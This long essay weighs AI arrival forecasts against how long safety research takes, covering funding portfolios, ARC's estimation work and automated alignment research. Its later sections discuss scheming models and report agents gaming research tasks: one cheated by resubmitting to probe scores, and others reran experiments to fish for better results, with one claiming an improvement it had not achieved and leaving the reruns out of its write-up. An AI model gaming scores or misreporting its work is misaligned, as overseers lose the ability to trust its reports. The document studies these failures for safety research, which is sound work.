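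The forecasters also answered at different times and under different assumptions. The panel answered six months before METR published. The AI Futures Project assumes that development will go as fast as is technically feasible, but the panel was not told to assume this. There is some evidence that the panel underestimated the pace of progress. It predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

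Forecasters disagree more deeply about what happens once AI can do AI research. If automated research leads quickly to superintelligence, the candidate events fall within a year or two of one another and the choice between them hardly matters. The AI Futures Project expects something like this. If experiments, chips or data hold progress back, or if success in research does not carry over to other occupations, the events could be decades apart. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that the existing evidence is not enough to forecast how automated AI research will develop, and that an "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

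Forecasters who agree on the method can still get different dates from it. In August, the AI Futures Project published a simple model based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the model, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

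The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound for the current uplift. From there, the same calculation takes almost nine doublings and gives a date in spring 2030. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would give a date in late 2027 if the starting uplift were 2. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

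People with inside information may also be right for reasons they cannot publish. Company leaders know about unreleased models and experiments, but they have more reason to exaggerate than outsiders do because they have products and shares to sell. It is hard to say how much weight each group's estimates deserve when the most informative evidence is secret.

### The case for a broad distribution

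In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than choose one of these forecasts. His own median for transformative AI, the essay's threshold for world-changing AI, is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Ord gives two reasons against a narrow forecast. Well-informed people disagree, and a narrow forecast leaves very little chance that those who disagree with it are closer to the truth. Many of them are also very uncertain themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the single most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert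 AI Panel*, found much the same among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Giving a single year hides this uncertainty. Ord suggests that a policymaker who understood Kokotajlo's distribution would conclude that AI of this kind could come next year or six presidential terms from now. He also warns against using uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is convenient, and against waiting for it to clear up, since it probably won't until the events have happened.

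The main difficulty with Ord's view is deciding how broad a forecast should be. Some forecasts are better than others, even when forecasters disagree, and he wrote before METR's November findings, which are a reason to move some probability towards the next few years. But the findings also support a broad forecast, because less than three months earlier the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model put the chance of as much AI-driven acceleration as METR's report implied at less than 4%. A forecast that misses by that much in one direction could also miss in the other.

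If a planner knows how long a project will take, a distribution like Ord's is enough to estimate the chance of finishing first. Ord thinks a new book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. This reduces the book's expected value by about 20%. Nobody knows how long a foundational research programme will take, so the planner also needs a distribution for when the research will finish.

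### The chance of finishing first

The following calculation is an illustration and not a forecast. It gives the research and the dangerous system each a constant chance of arriving per unit of time, which makes both waiting times exponential. Let r be the rate for research and c the rate for the dangerous system. Each rate is 0.693 divided by the median time in years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If someone delays development by D years, the chance that the research finishes first is

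1 − e^(−rD) × c/(c + r).

The part after the minus sign is the chance that the research finishes too late. During the delay, only the research can finish, and e^(−rD) is the chance that it doesn't. After the delay, the dangerous system can also arrive, and c/(c + r) is the chance that it comes first. The research is too late only if both of these happen, so the formula multiplies their chances.

For the group that expects to need 20 years when others will build dangerous systems in 5, treating both numbers as medians gives an r of about 0.035 and a c of about 0.139. Without a delay, the dangerous system is four times as likely as the research to come first, so the research has a 20% chance of finishing first. A 2-year delay raises that chance to 25%, and a 10-year delay raises it to 43%.

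With fixed dates, the group needs a delay of more than 15 years to finish first. When both dates are uncertain, it has some chance of finishing first without a delay, but a 15-year delay raises that chance to only 52%, and reaching 90% would take a 60-year delay.

When there is no delay, the formula simplifies to the arrival median divided by the sum of the two medians. The choice of event and forecaster makes a large difference. If the research median stays at 20 years, an arrival median of one year, close to the AI Futures Project's forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, gives a 5% chance of finishing first. Ord's 12 years gives 38%. The expert panel's 24 years, leaving aside its 20% chance of no AGI this century, gives 55%.

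The median time needed for the research matters just as much. If safety problems took as long to solve as the mathematical conjectures in the AI Impacts analysis, which had a half-life of 117 years, the chance of finishing the research before powerful systems arrive would be 4%, assuming a median arrival time of 5 years.

Someone who cannot decide between the one-year and 24-year forecasts could give each a 50% weight. The overall chance of finishing first is then about 30%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the 24-year forecast. Even so, a two-year delay helps more under the one-year forecast, where it adds about 6 percentage points, than under the 24-year forecast, where it adds 3, because a delay helps only when the research would otherwise have been late.

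### What the formula leaves out

An exponential distribution for research time allows the answer to come tomorrow, which is unrealistic if the work contains serial steps that nobody can skip. Suppose instead that no result is possible in the first 10 years and that the research then has a median of 10 more years, so the overall median is still 20. With an arrival median of 5 years, there is a 25% chance that the dangerous system has not arrived after 10 years. If it hasn't, the research has a one in three chance of finishing first. The overall chance of finishing first is therefore about 8%, less than half the original 20%.

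The table compares this with other changes, each made to the base example separately.

| Assumption | No delay | 2-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 20% | 25% | 43% |
| No result possible in the first 10 years, same median | 8% | 11% | 33% |
| 30% chance that the problem has no solution | 14% | 18% | 30% |
| Research runs at half speed during the delay | 20% | 23% | 33% |
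| Arrival median of 1 year | 5% | 11% | 33% |
| Arrival median of 24 years | 55% | 58% | 68% |

The base example assumes that a solution exists and that researchers would eventually find it. If there is a 30% chance that they never will, every estimated chance of success is multiplied by 0.7, and no delay can raise it above 70%. Researchers could also find a solution before powerful systems arrive and still be too late if developers need time to apply it. If developers need two years, a two-year delay only restores the original 20% chance.

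Treating the two times as independent is harder to defend. AI that speeds up its own development could also speed up safety research, which would help most when dangerous systems are close. But a delay in building new models could deprive safety researchers of the systems they need to study. If this halved their speed, a 10-year delay would allow only as much research as five years at the normal speed. Assuming independence can also overstate a slow programme's chance of finishing first. In the extreme case where the same conditions speed up or slow down both kinds of work in proportion, the research always takes four times as long as building the dangerous system, so it never finishes first without a delay.

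The exponential form also fits Ord's uncertainty poorly. With his median of 12 years, it gives an 80% interval of about 2 to 40 years, compared with his 3 to 100. His longer tail gives slow research a better chance of succeeding, but the added chance comes from futures where powerful AI takes many decades to arrive.

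## Choosing what to research when the deadline is unknown

A funder who accepts a forecast as broad as Ord's still has to decide what to pay for this year. Some projects, such as better monitoring of existing models, could produce useful results within two years. Others, such as a general theory of what trained networks compute, may need ten years or more. If dangerous systems arrive in 2028, only the monitoring will be ready. If they arrive in 2045, today's monitoring will be long out of date, but there will have been time to develop the theory.

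### Which work is better done early

In a 2014 essay for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Ord asked how the value of work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) depends on when people do it. He first considered nearsightedness, his term for the difficulty of seeing far ahead which work will matter. Someone could spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Someone who starts later knows more, so they are less likely to waste their effort. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

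Other work gains from an early start. If a whole field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more effort. Training early in a career is useful for more years. A movement's growth compounds, and Ord thought that an hour spent early on building one could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Research with many steps that must be done in order also has to begin early, but he was least certain about this. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, far less than the 25-year pieces of work in Soares's model.

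Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on strategy, training and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real or make the subject respectable among academics. At the time, a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. That decade is now over, and the same reasoning leads to different advice because the threat is easier to see and a newly recruited student may have two years to contribute instead of 25.

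The 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* argues that long projects can still be worthwhile. If a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, the essay's guess is that it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that powerful AI arrives first. The essay suggests that people working on AI risk probably undervalue such options, including foundational research and founding new fields. It also advises them to depend less on the details of today's world, since the leading companies, the technology and the government in power could all be different by 2035.

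### The case for favouring early arrival

Ord's colleague Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early, a point Ord later added to his 2014 essay. Nobody knows when a risk will arrive, but more people will probably join the field in later years. If AI comes soon, only a few people will have worked on its risks, and because extra work has diminishing returns, each additional person will make more difference. It will also be too late to prepare for that case afterward.

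Suppose, for illustration, that researchers will have done 100 person-years of work if AI arrives early and 1,000 if it arrives late, and that each doubling of the total reduces the risk by the same amount. An extra person-year is then worth ten times as much in the early case, so early arrival would deserve slightly more attention than late arrival even if its probability were only 10%.

People who favour short timelines also argue that an AI takeover is more likely when society has less time to prepare, so there is more risk to remove. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts both points but disputes the conclusion. It defines leverage as the impact a strategy would have if a particular timeline were correct, so a planner still has to multiply leverage by the probability of that timeline.

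### Three scenarios for leverage

Forethought compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely automates it first, progress afterwards is rapid, and governments are about as unprepared as they are now. The safety community has plenty of money but cannot spend most of it in time. In the 2035 scenario, China might be ahead, and society has had years to get used to weaker AI. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the transition is probably slower, so people may be able to employ large numbers of human-level AI workers before superintelligence arrives.

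Longer timelines give the safety community more time to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources two to six times. But governments and other funders would also have more time to act, and might deal with the danger without the community's help.

The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how well the future would go without one. It could still go badly if, for example, fewer than 20 people controlled nearly all the world's resources. Two people at Forethought separately estimated the chances of avoiding several such failures and multiplied them. For 2027, one of them estimated a 0.76 chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, 0.97 of avoiding other catastrophes, 0.57 of putting people with good enough values in charge, and 0.50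 of avoiding serious mistakes as those values develop, which gives about 0.21 overall. The same person's overall figures were 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other person's were much lower, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043 for the same three years, but were also highest for 2035.

On these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 29% or 54% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, so reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in 2027. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well achieve that larger reduction, and so should concentrate on short timelines. It thinks funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because turning money into trained researchers and working organisations takes time. For work that improves a future in which no takeover happens, such as preventing coups,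 Forethought tentatively favours the 2045 scenario, because society is more likely to survive to benefit from the work.

The numbers support this only weakly. Both estimators describe many of their inputs as guesses, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. The distinction between people and money is more convincing because it does not rely on those numbers. Funders also have to weigh how likely each date is. A funder who thinks 2027 is four times as likely as 2035 would need a difference in leverage much larger than 54% to justify concentrating on 2035.

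### Leaving unfinished work for AI researchers

Nesov's proposal to hand unfinished research to AI systems gives a reason to begin a ten-year project even if only two years remain. In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, he argues that the better people understand a line of research beforehand, the better they can direct the AI and judge which results to pursue. He applies this especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which might take human researchers decades to make useful on their own. The argument matters less for interpretability, which may be useful sooner.

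An unknown deadline changes which parts of a long project should come first. One reader suggested postponing work that needs a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy. Another thought it was most valuable to have a way to verify an approach ready, so that people could hand the work to AI and check the results.

One commenter objected that finishing sooner does not help if dangerous AI also arrives sooner. In the formula for finishing first, multiplying both rates by ten leaves the chance of success unchanged when there is no delay. This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI assistance alone to make a slow programme finish in time, but a weaker reply to Nesov, because work done in advance reduces what the AI has left to do. The disagreement is about how much work an unfinished theory saves, and a theory based on the wrong concepts could save none.

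The commenters also disagreed about who would choose the AI's research topics. Some argued that if companies keep their best models and most of their computing power for themselves, an agenda their leaders dislike may not be pursued. Others answered that several companies compete, and only one has to keep selling access. A more sceptical reader estimated that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, since theory takes time away from work on existing systems or policy. This reader also suspected that theorists find Nesov's argument attractive because it justifies what they already do.

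### Work that cannot wait until the end

If future researchers will have better tools and real systems to study, a funder might save money for them. In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) considers how much safety work can be left until just before, or even after, someone starts experimenting with AI that could get irreversibly out of control. He calls work done at that stage endgame safety. Some of it cannot happen earlier. For example, nobody can test the system's code before it is written.

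Byrnes rejects hurrying towards the endgame so that this work can begin. He compares this to having every safety researcher hibernate for some years and then return to work, when they could have used those years and still done the endgame work afterwards. One reader doubted that anyone seriously held the view he was attacking. Another described a case in which an early endgame might be better. If three companies have the leading models and one of them concentrates on safety, perhaps a third of automated research will go to safety. If five less careful companies catch up first, the share might fall to an eighth. This assumes that the early systems can do useful safety research and are safe enough to be trusted with it.

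He also rejects the argument that resources should move from present research to endgame research because later researchers will know more. Those researchers will be under severe time pressure, because someone less careful may deploy a similar system if they wait. They will not be able to hire and train good people quickly. New concepts and complex supporting tools can take years to develop, and new concepts can take even longer to win acceptance. Researchers who see a system deceive people will not necessarily know how to stop it, and a hurried fix might only make the deception harder to detect. If the remedy is to rebuild the system on different principles, a competitor's finished design will already be far ahead.

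He thinks people should plan for both kinds of work, which is hard to dispute but doesn't tell a funder how to divide the money. Anytime alignment gives part of an answer. A team imagines learning that transformative AI could be built within a few months using today's techniques, and writes down exactly what it would do. The plan might be to train an AI for one useful task, such as a specific kind of safety research, but test it first in restricted experiments. The team would state what behaviour it must see before continuing and which activities it would restrict during further training. It would then estimate the chance of catastrophe under the plan, ask critics to explain why they disagree, and revise the plan.

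Such a plan takes a small team months, and it also helps with choosing long-term research. If the team's estimate is high because nobody can tell a deceptive model from an honest one, the ten-year projects can work on that problem. The plan needs regular revision, since an experiment that would have reassured people about last year's model may be useless for the next one.

### The Alignment Research Center's bet

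The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, is trying to close a gap of this kind. Developers usually estimate how often a model fails by running it on many inputs and counting the failures. They can learn almost nothing this way about a catastrophic failure too rare to appear in the sample. ARC wants to calculate the probability of such a failure from the network's internal structure instead, and then train the network to reduce that probability.

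Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only when three conditions are all met, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Testing would need about 10^18 samples to see the catastrophe once. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, about three million samples are enough to estimate the three chances separately, and multiplying them gives 10^−18.

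ARC has turned this hope into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, that for any network design there is a procedure that takes the network's weights and a reasonably short explanation of their structure, and estimates the network's average output at least as well as sampling does. Given the computing time of N runs, the procedure's average squared error should be no more than the variance of the output divided by N, which is the expected squared error from N random samples. In a stronger version, a computer can find the explanation in about the time it takes to train the network. The explanation need not make sense to a human, and could be as large and as hard to read as the network itself.

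The procedure must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, it may not rely on the assumption that a network behaves the same way on unexamined inputs as on examined ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs, an estimate based on sampling would be that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimate would include only those hundred results unless the network's structure gave a reason to expect the same output elsewhere. A deceptive model's good behaviour in tests would therefore not count as evidence about its behaviour on other inputs.

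During 2025, ARC found procedures that matched sampling on several mathematical problems involving random objects. In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presented a method for multilayer perceptrons with random weights. These are simple neural networks in which each layer feeds the next. Without running any inputs through the network, the method starts from the known statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the averages, the correlations between pairs of neurons and, for more accuracy, the relationships among larger groups.

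They proved that for networks of a fixed depth, and at high enough accuracy, the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the number of neurons in each layer. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight, the most elaborate versions were less efficient than sampling. The results for rare events are closest to ARC's purpose. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%, while sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than guessing zero.

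These networks were untrained, however, and their inputs came from a simple bell-curve distribution. When Wu and colleagues used the method to train a tiny network, it worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because its guarantees apply only to random weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since opened a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks. The centre's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by the researcher Michael Winer, reports that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. ARC has also spent very little time on real-world inputs, or on what behaviour the finished system should reward. Winer writes that continued failure to find good small examples of learned structure would be a huge red flag.

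Christiano has returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), he puts a 20–30% chance on existing alignment and control methods breaking down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. People would then need a new approach, and he thinks slowing development would probably gain them months or years, not decades. He expects that period to be chaotic, with immediate threats taking up people's attention. AI might still produce poor conceptual research, and humans might struggle to judge unfamiliar solutions quickly enough to rely on them. He would therefore like as much of the thinking as possible to be done beforehand.

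He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years would reduce takeover risk by a couple of per cent of its present level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He is fairly confident that network behaviour has explanations, but puts the chance that finding them is about as tractable as training the network at less than 50%. He told one commenter that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. Another commenter doubted that a complete explanation would be enough, because whether an action fits someone's intentions depends on the person and the situation as well as the model.

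Christiano also concedes that most technical people should probably work on a different problem, which is that existing methods may be able to work in the other 70–80% of cases and still fail because companies apply them badly. ARC is attractive to a funder despite the long odds because it could be proved wrong sooner than most foundational programmes. Christiano thinks that if the bet fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. In September, he also joined OpenAI's board, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). This may help with the problem that Nesov's commenters raised, since ARC's methods would need a developer willing to use them.

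### An illustrative portfolio

This example uses invented numbers to show how a funder could combine these arguments. In it, dangerous AI arrives at the end of 2028, 2038 or 2048, and the funder can support two-year work, ten-year work or both, starting now. Spending the whole budget on two-year work produces 4 points of benefit if AI arrives in 2028. It produces 1 point if AI arrives on either later date, because the methods will have aged and someone could do similar work nearer the time. Spending the whole budget on ten-year work produces nothing if AI arrives in 2028 and 4 points if it arrives on either later date, after allowing for the chance that the work fails.

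Each kind of work has diminishing returns, so a quarter of the budget buys half of the possible benefit. Let A be the expected benefit of spending everything on two-year work, and B the same for ten-year work. If a share s goes to ten-year work, the total expected benefit is A√(1 − s) + B√s, which is highest when

s = B² / (A² + B²).

If the chances of the three dates are 50%, 30% and 20%, A is 2.5 and B is 2, so ten-year work should get 39% of the money. In the table's last column, unfinished ten-year work gets 1 point if AI arrives in 2028, in line with Nesov's argument.

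| Chance of arrival in 2028, 2038 and 2048 | Ten-year share if unfinished work is worthless | Ten-year share if unfinished work keeps a quarter of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 80% | 82% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 39% | 50% |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 5% | 18% |

Nesov's argument makes the largest proportional difference for people who expect AI very soon. In the bottom row, it more than triples the share for ten-year work. If unfinished work keeps only a tenth of its value, as his sceptical commenter suggested, that share is 10%.

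The ten-year share in the middle row also depends on the other arguments. If more people will work on the problem later, as Cotton-Barratt expected, the funder's contribution will count for less at the later dates. Halving all the benefits for 2038 and 2048 to reflect this reduces the share from 39% to 16%. Weighting the three dates instead by Forethought's estimates of how good the future would be, which are for slightly earlier years, raises the share from 39% to about 40% with one person's estimates and 50% with the other's. In this example, a funder would learn more from finding out how crowded the field will be than from refining the first person's estimates.

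The split should also change as time passes. A ten-year project has to begin by 2028 to be ready in 2038, while a two-year project can begin as late as 2036. A funder who is unsure about a foundational project can pay for its first year and look at the results instead of waiting for the forecasts to agree, which could mean starting too late.

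## Handing unfinished safety research to AI systems

Most of the calculations so far assume that safety research moves at the speed of human researchers. If AI systems made it five times as fast, a 20-year programme would take four years and could finish before dangerous systems arrive in year five. This is the strongest reply to the deadline problem, and AI companies have begun to act on it. Anthropic argues that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace.

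Automated alignment research means using AI systems to work out how to align other AI systems. OpenAI's Superalignment team intended to work this way. The approach can solve the deadline problem only if AI produces good research soon enough and people can tell that it is good.

### How the plan would work

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, describe a typical version of the plan before criticising it.

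The plan starts with an AI agent that can write code, run experiments and design tests. Its developers first confirm that it is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Many copies of this agent, Agent 0, then work with human researchers on ways to align its successor, Agent 1. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which joins the team that assesses Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence.

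The hope is that people today won't have to align superintelligence directly, because each agent could do the research needed to align the next one if the next is only slightly more capable. People would do less as the cycle continued. At first they would choose the questions and judge what the results mean. Later, agents would invent their own measures of alignment and write much of the assessment, while people acted more like a funding body that reads reports from its grant holders.

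A mistake in one handover can affect every later one. If each handover independently had a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row were all sound would be about 60%.

### Mathematical problems solved with AI in 2026

The best evidence that AI can compress decades of research comes from mathematics. *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that people using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

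In an earlier attempt, Anthropic found that Claude could not resolve the Riemann hypothesis, though it produced a new partial result. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the full hypothesis with Claude on 20 November, after about six weeks of work. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that he steered the search towards certain approaches, and that Claude gradually took on more of the work and far surpassed him by the end.

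Historically, half of mathematical conjectures were still open after 117 years, but that record is now a poor guide to how long a precisely stated problem will stay open. If safety research consisted of such problems, a funder could reasonably expect AI to finish much of it within a few years.

It is less clear how far this ability extends. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that whatever solved the Riemann hypothesis does not generalise far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Yudkowsky was more alarmed. He regarded solving the hypothesis as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI that people had named in advance, and compared the announcement to a private company revealing a huge stock of partly enriched uranium. If he is right, AI became capable of helping with safety research at about the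 time it became dangerous.

### What a proof checker can settle

Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. He does not yet understand all of it, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician James Maynard said no human fully does. Specialists still certified the proof in a day. Their tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that the proof used no additional assumptions. Several independent programs then checked the steps.

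On the day Alpöge announced his proof, another mathematician announced a rival one, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months before, and they were still working through it when Understanding AI wrote about the two proofs. Alpöge's proof was quicker to check, even though nobody could read it, because software could do the checking.

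This works only when people agree on what the theorem should state. Before an AI system could produce a Lean proof that a particular network will never deceive its users, somebody would have to define deception in terms of the network's calculations. They would have to decide what the network "believes", which outputs count as misleading and which situations the proof covers. Lean could confirm every step even if the definition left out the behaviour people feared. Researchers disagree about such definitions, and they can't use software to determine which one is right.

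Some safety work is closer to mathematics. The Alignment Research Center has turned part of its agenda into a conjecture about estimating a network's average output, and AI systems that could prove the Riemann hypothesis might help with it. But the centre still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", a term it needs. Turning a vague worry into a precise question can make AI much more useful, but deciding whether the question still captures the worry takes judgement.

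### Automated research on measurable safety problems

Researchers can score solutions to many safety problems even when they can't prove them correct. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents work on one such problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People will face a similar problem when they supervise AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

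In a study by Wen and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a test of which chatbot replies people prefer. Nine AI agents working in parallel for five days reached 0.97 and cost about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, though another promising one failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on a production model, it improved the result by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly.

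The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, an agent could work out the correct answer to a question by changing its answer, resubmitting everything and seeing whether the score rose.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a broader test on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. For each problem, a team of five agents read the existing research, proposed training methods and tried them on small models for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and the evaluation disqualified any method that significantly reduced a model's general ability. On all ten problems, the leading method improved results on a further test the agents did not know existed. The gains also carried over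 to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one problem from a subset of seven. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150. But the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Each winning agent method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its advantage was luck.

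Chen and colleagues also tried something close to one handover in the plan. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the early version's score on an automated audit of its behaviour rose to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten problems.

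These results are good evidence for using AI on safety failures that people can already describe and measure. They are weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought to test for, which are a large part of what foundational research is meant to address.

### Research that agents could not finish

Agents have done much worse when asked for a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models tried to match a recent human invention they had never seen, a training technique that lets an AI system teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, with no internet access, to find a new technique that beat a strong existing method.

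Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% with equal training time, because it slowed training down. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, though the model claimed it had. Both models reran almost identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all. Two newer models had probably read about the human technique in training but also fell short of it. They had trouble carrying out the idea, so a shortage of ideas was only part of the problem.

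That test still had a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments.

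The agents did all the engineering themselves, which surprised most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had polled beforehand. But their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

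Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the agents, which dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Their main weakness was instead poor judgement about what was worth doing. Poor judgement may be harder to correct than dishonesty about a score, because a reviewer needs to understand the whole problem to notice it.

Both studies are small. Epoch used one invention, and Kirgis and colleagues used two papers. The graders in the Kirgis study also knew that AI had written the submissions, and had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. The models have improved since then. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

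Agents may need little further human guidance once somebody has decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, but people had already chosen the tests in that study. The result is therefore compatible with *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied agents that create new tests for AI and found that people still played a pivotal part in coming up with ideas. Much of foundational research is deciding what to measure, so agents may need more human help there.

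### Errors that nobody notices

If agents fail to find a way to align the next system, people can see the failure and stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about research that looks convincing and passes review but is wrong.

They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can readily agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, where they cannot. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't write down a rule. Others are hard because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. For example, researchers cannot put a powerful AI system in a position to cause a disaster to see what it does, so they have to judge how much its answers in a harmless test reveal about its behaviour in a dangerous situation.

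Combining evidence is another task of this kind. Suppose ten papers each halve the estimated odds that a model is scheming, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models work, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the probability is about 5%. Treating the papers as independent could therefore make the estimate too low by a factor of about 50, even if each paper were sound on its own terms. Copies of one AI system share training and ways of reasoning, so their work is likely to have more hidden dependencies like this than work by different people.

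Human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training a system to win human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI systems also make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model, which few people would think to check. The amount of work to review is also a problem, even in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* describes thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs that mathematicians still have to go through.

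In most sciences, researchers correct their errors by trying again. A mistake in work to make a model more capable usually results in a worse model, and the researcher can start over. If developers deploy a misaligned superintelligence because of a mistaken safety assessment, they may not get a second attempt.

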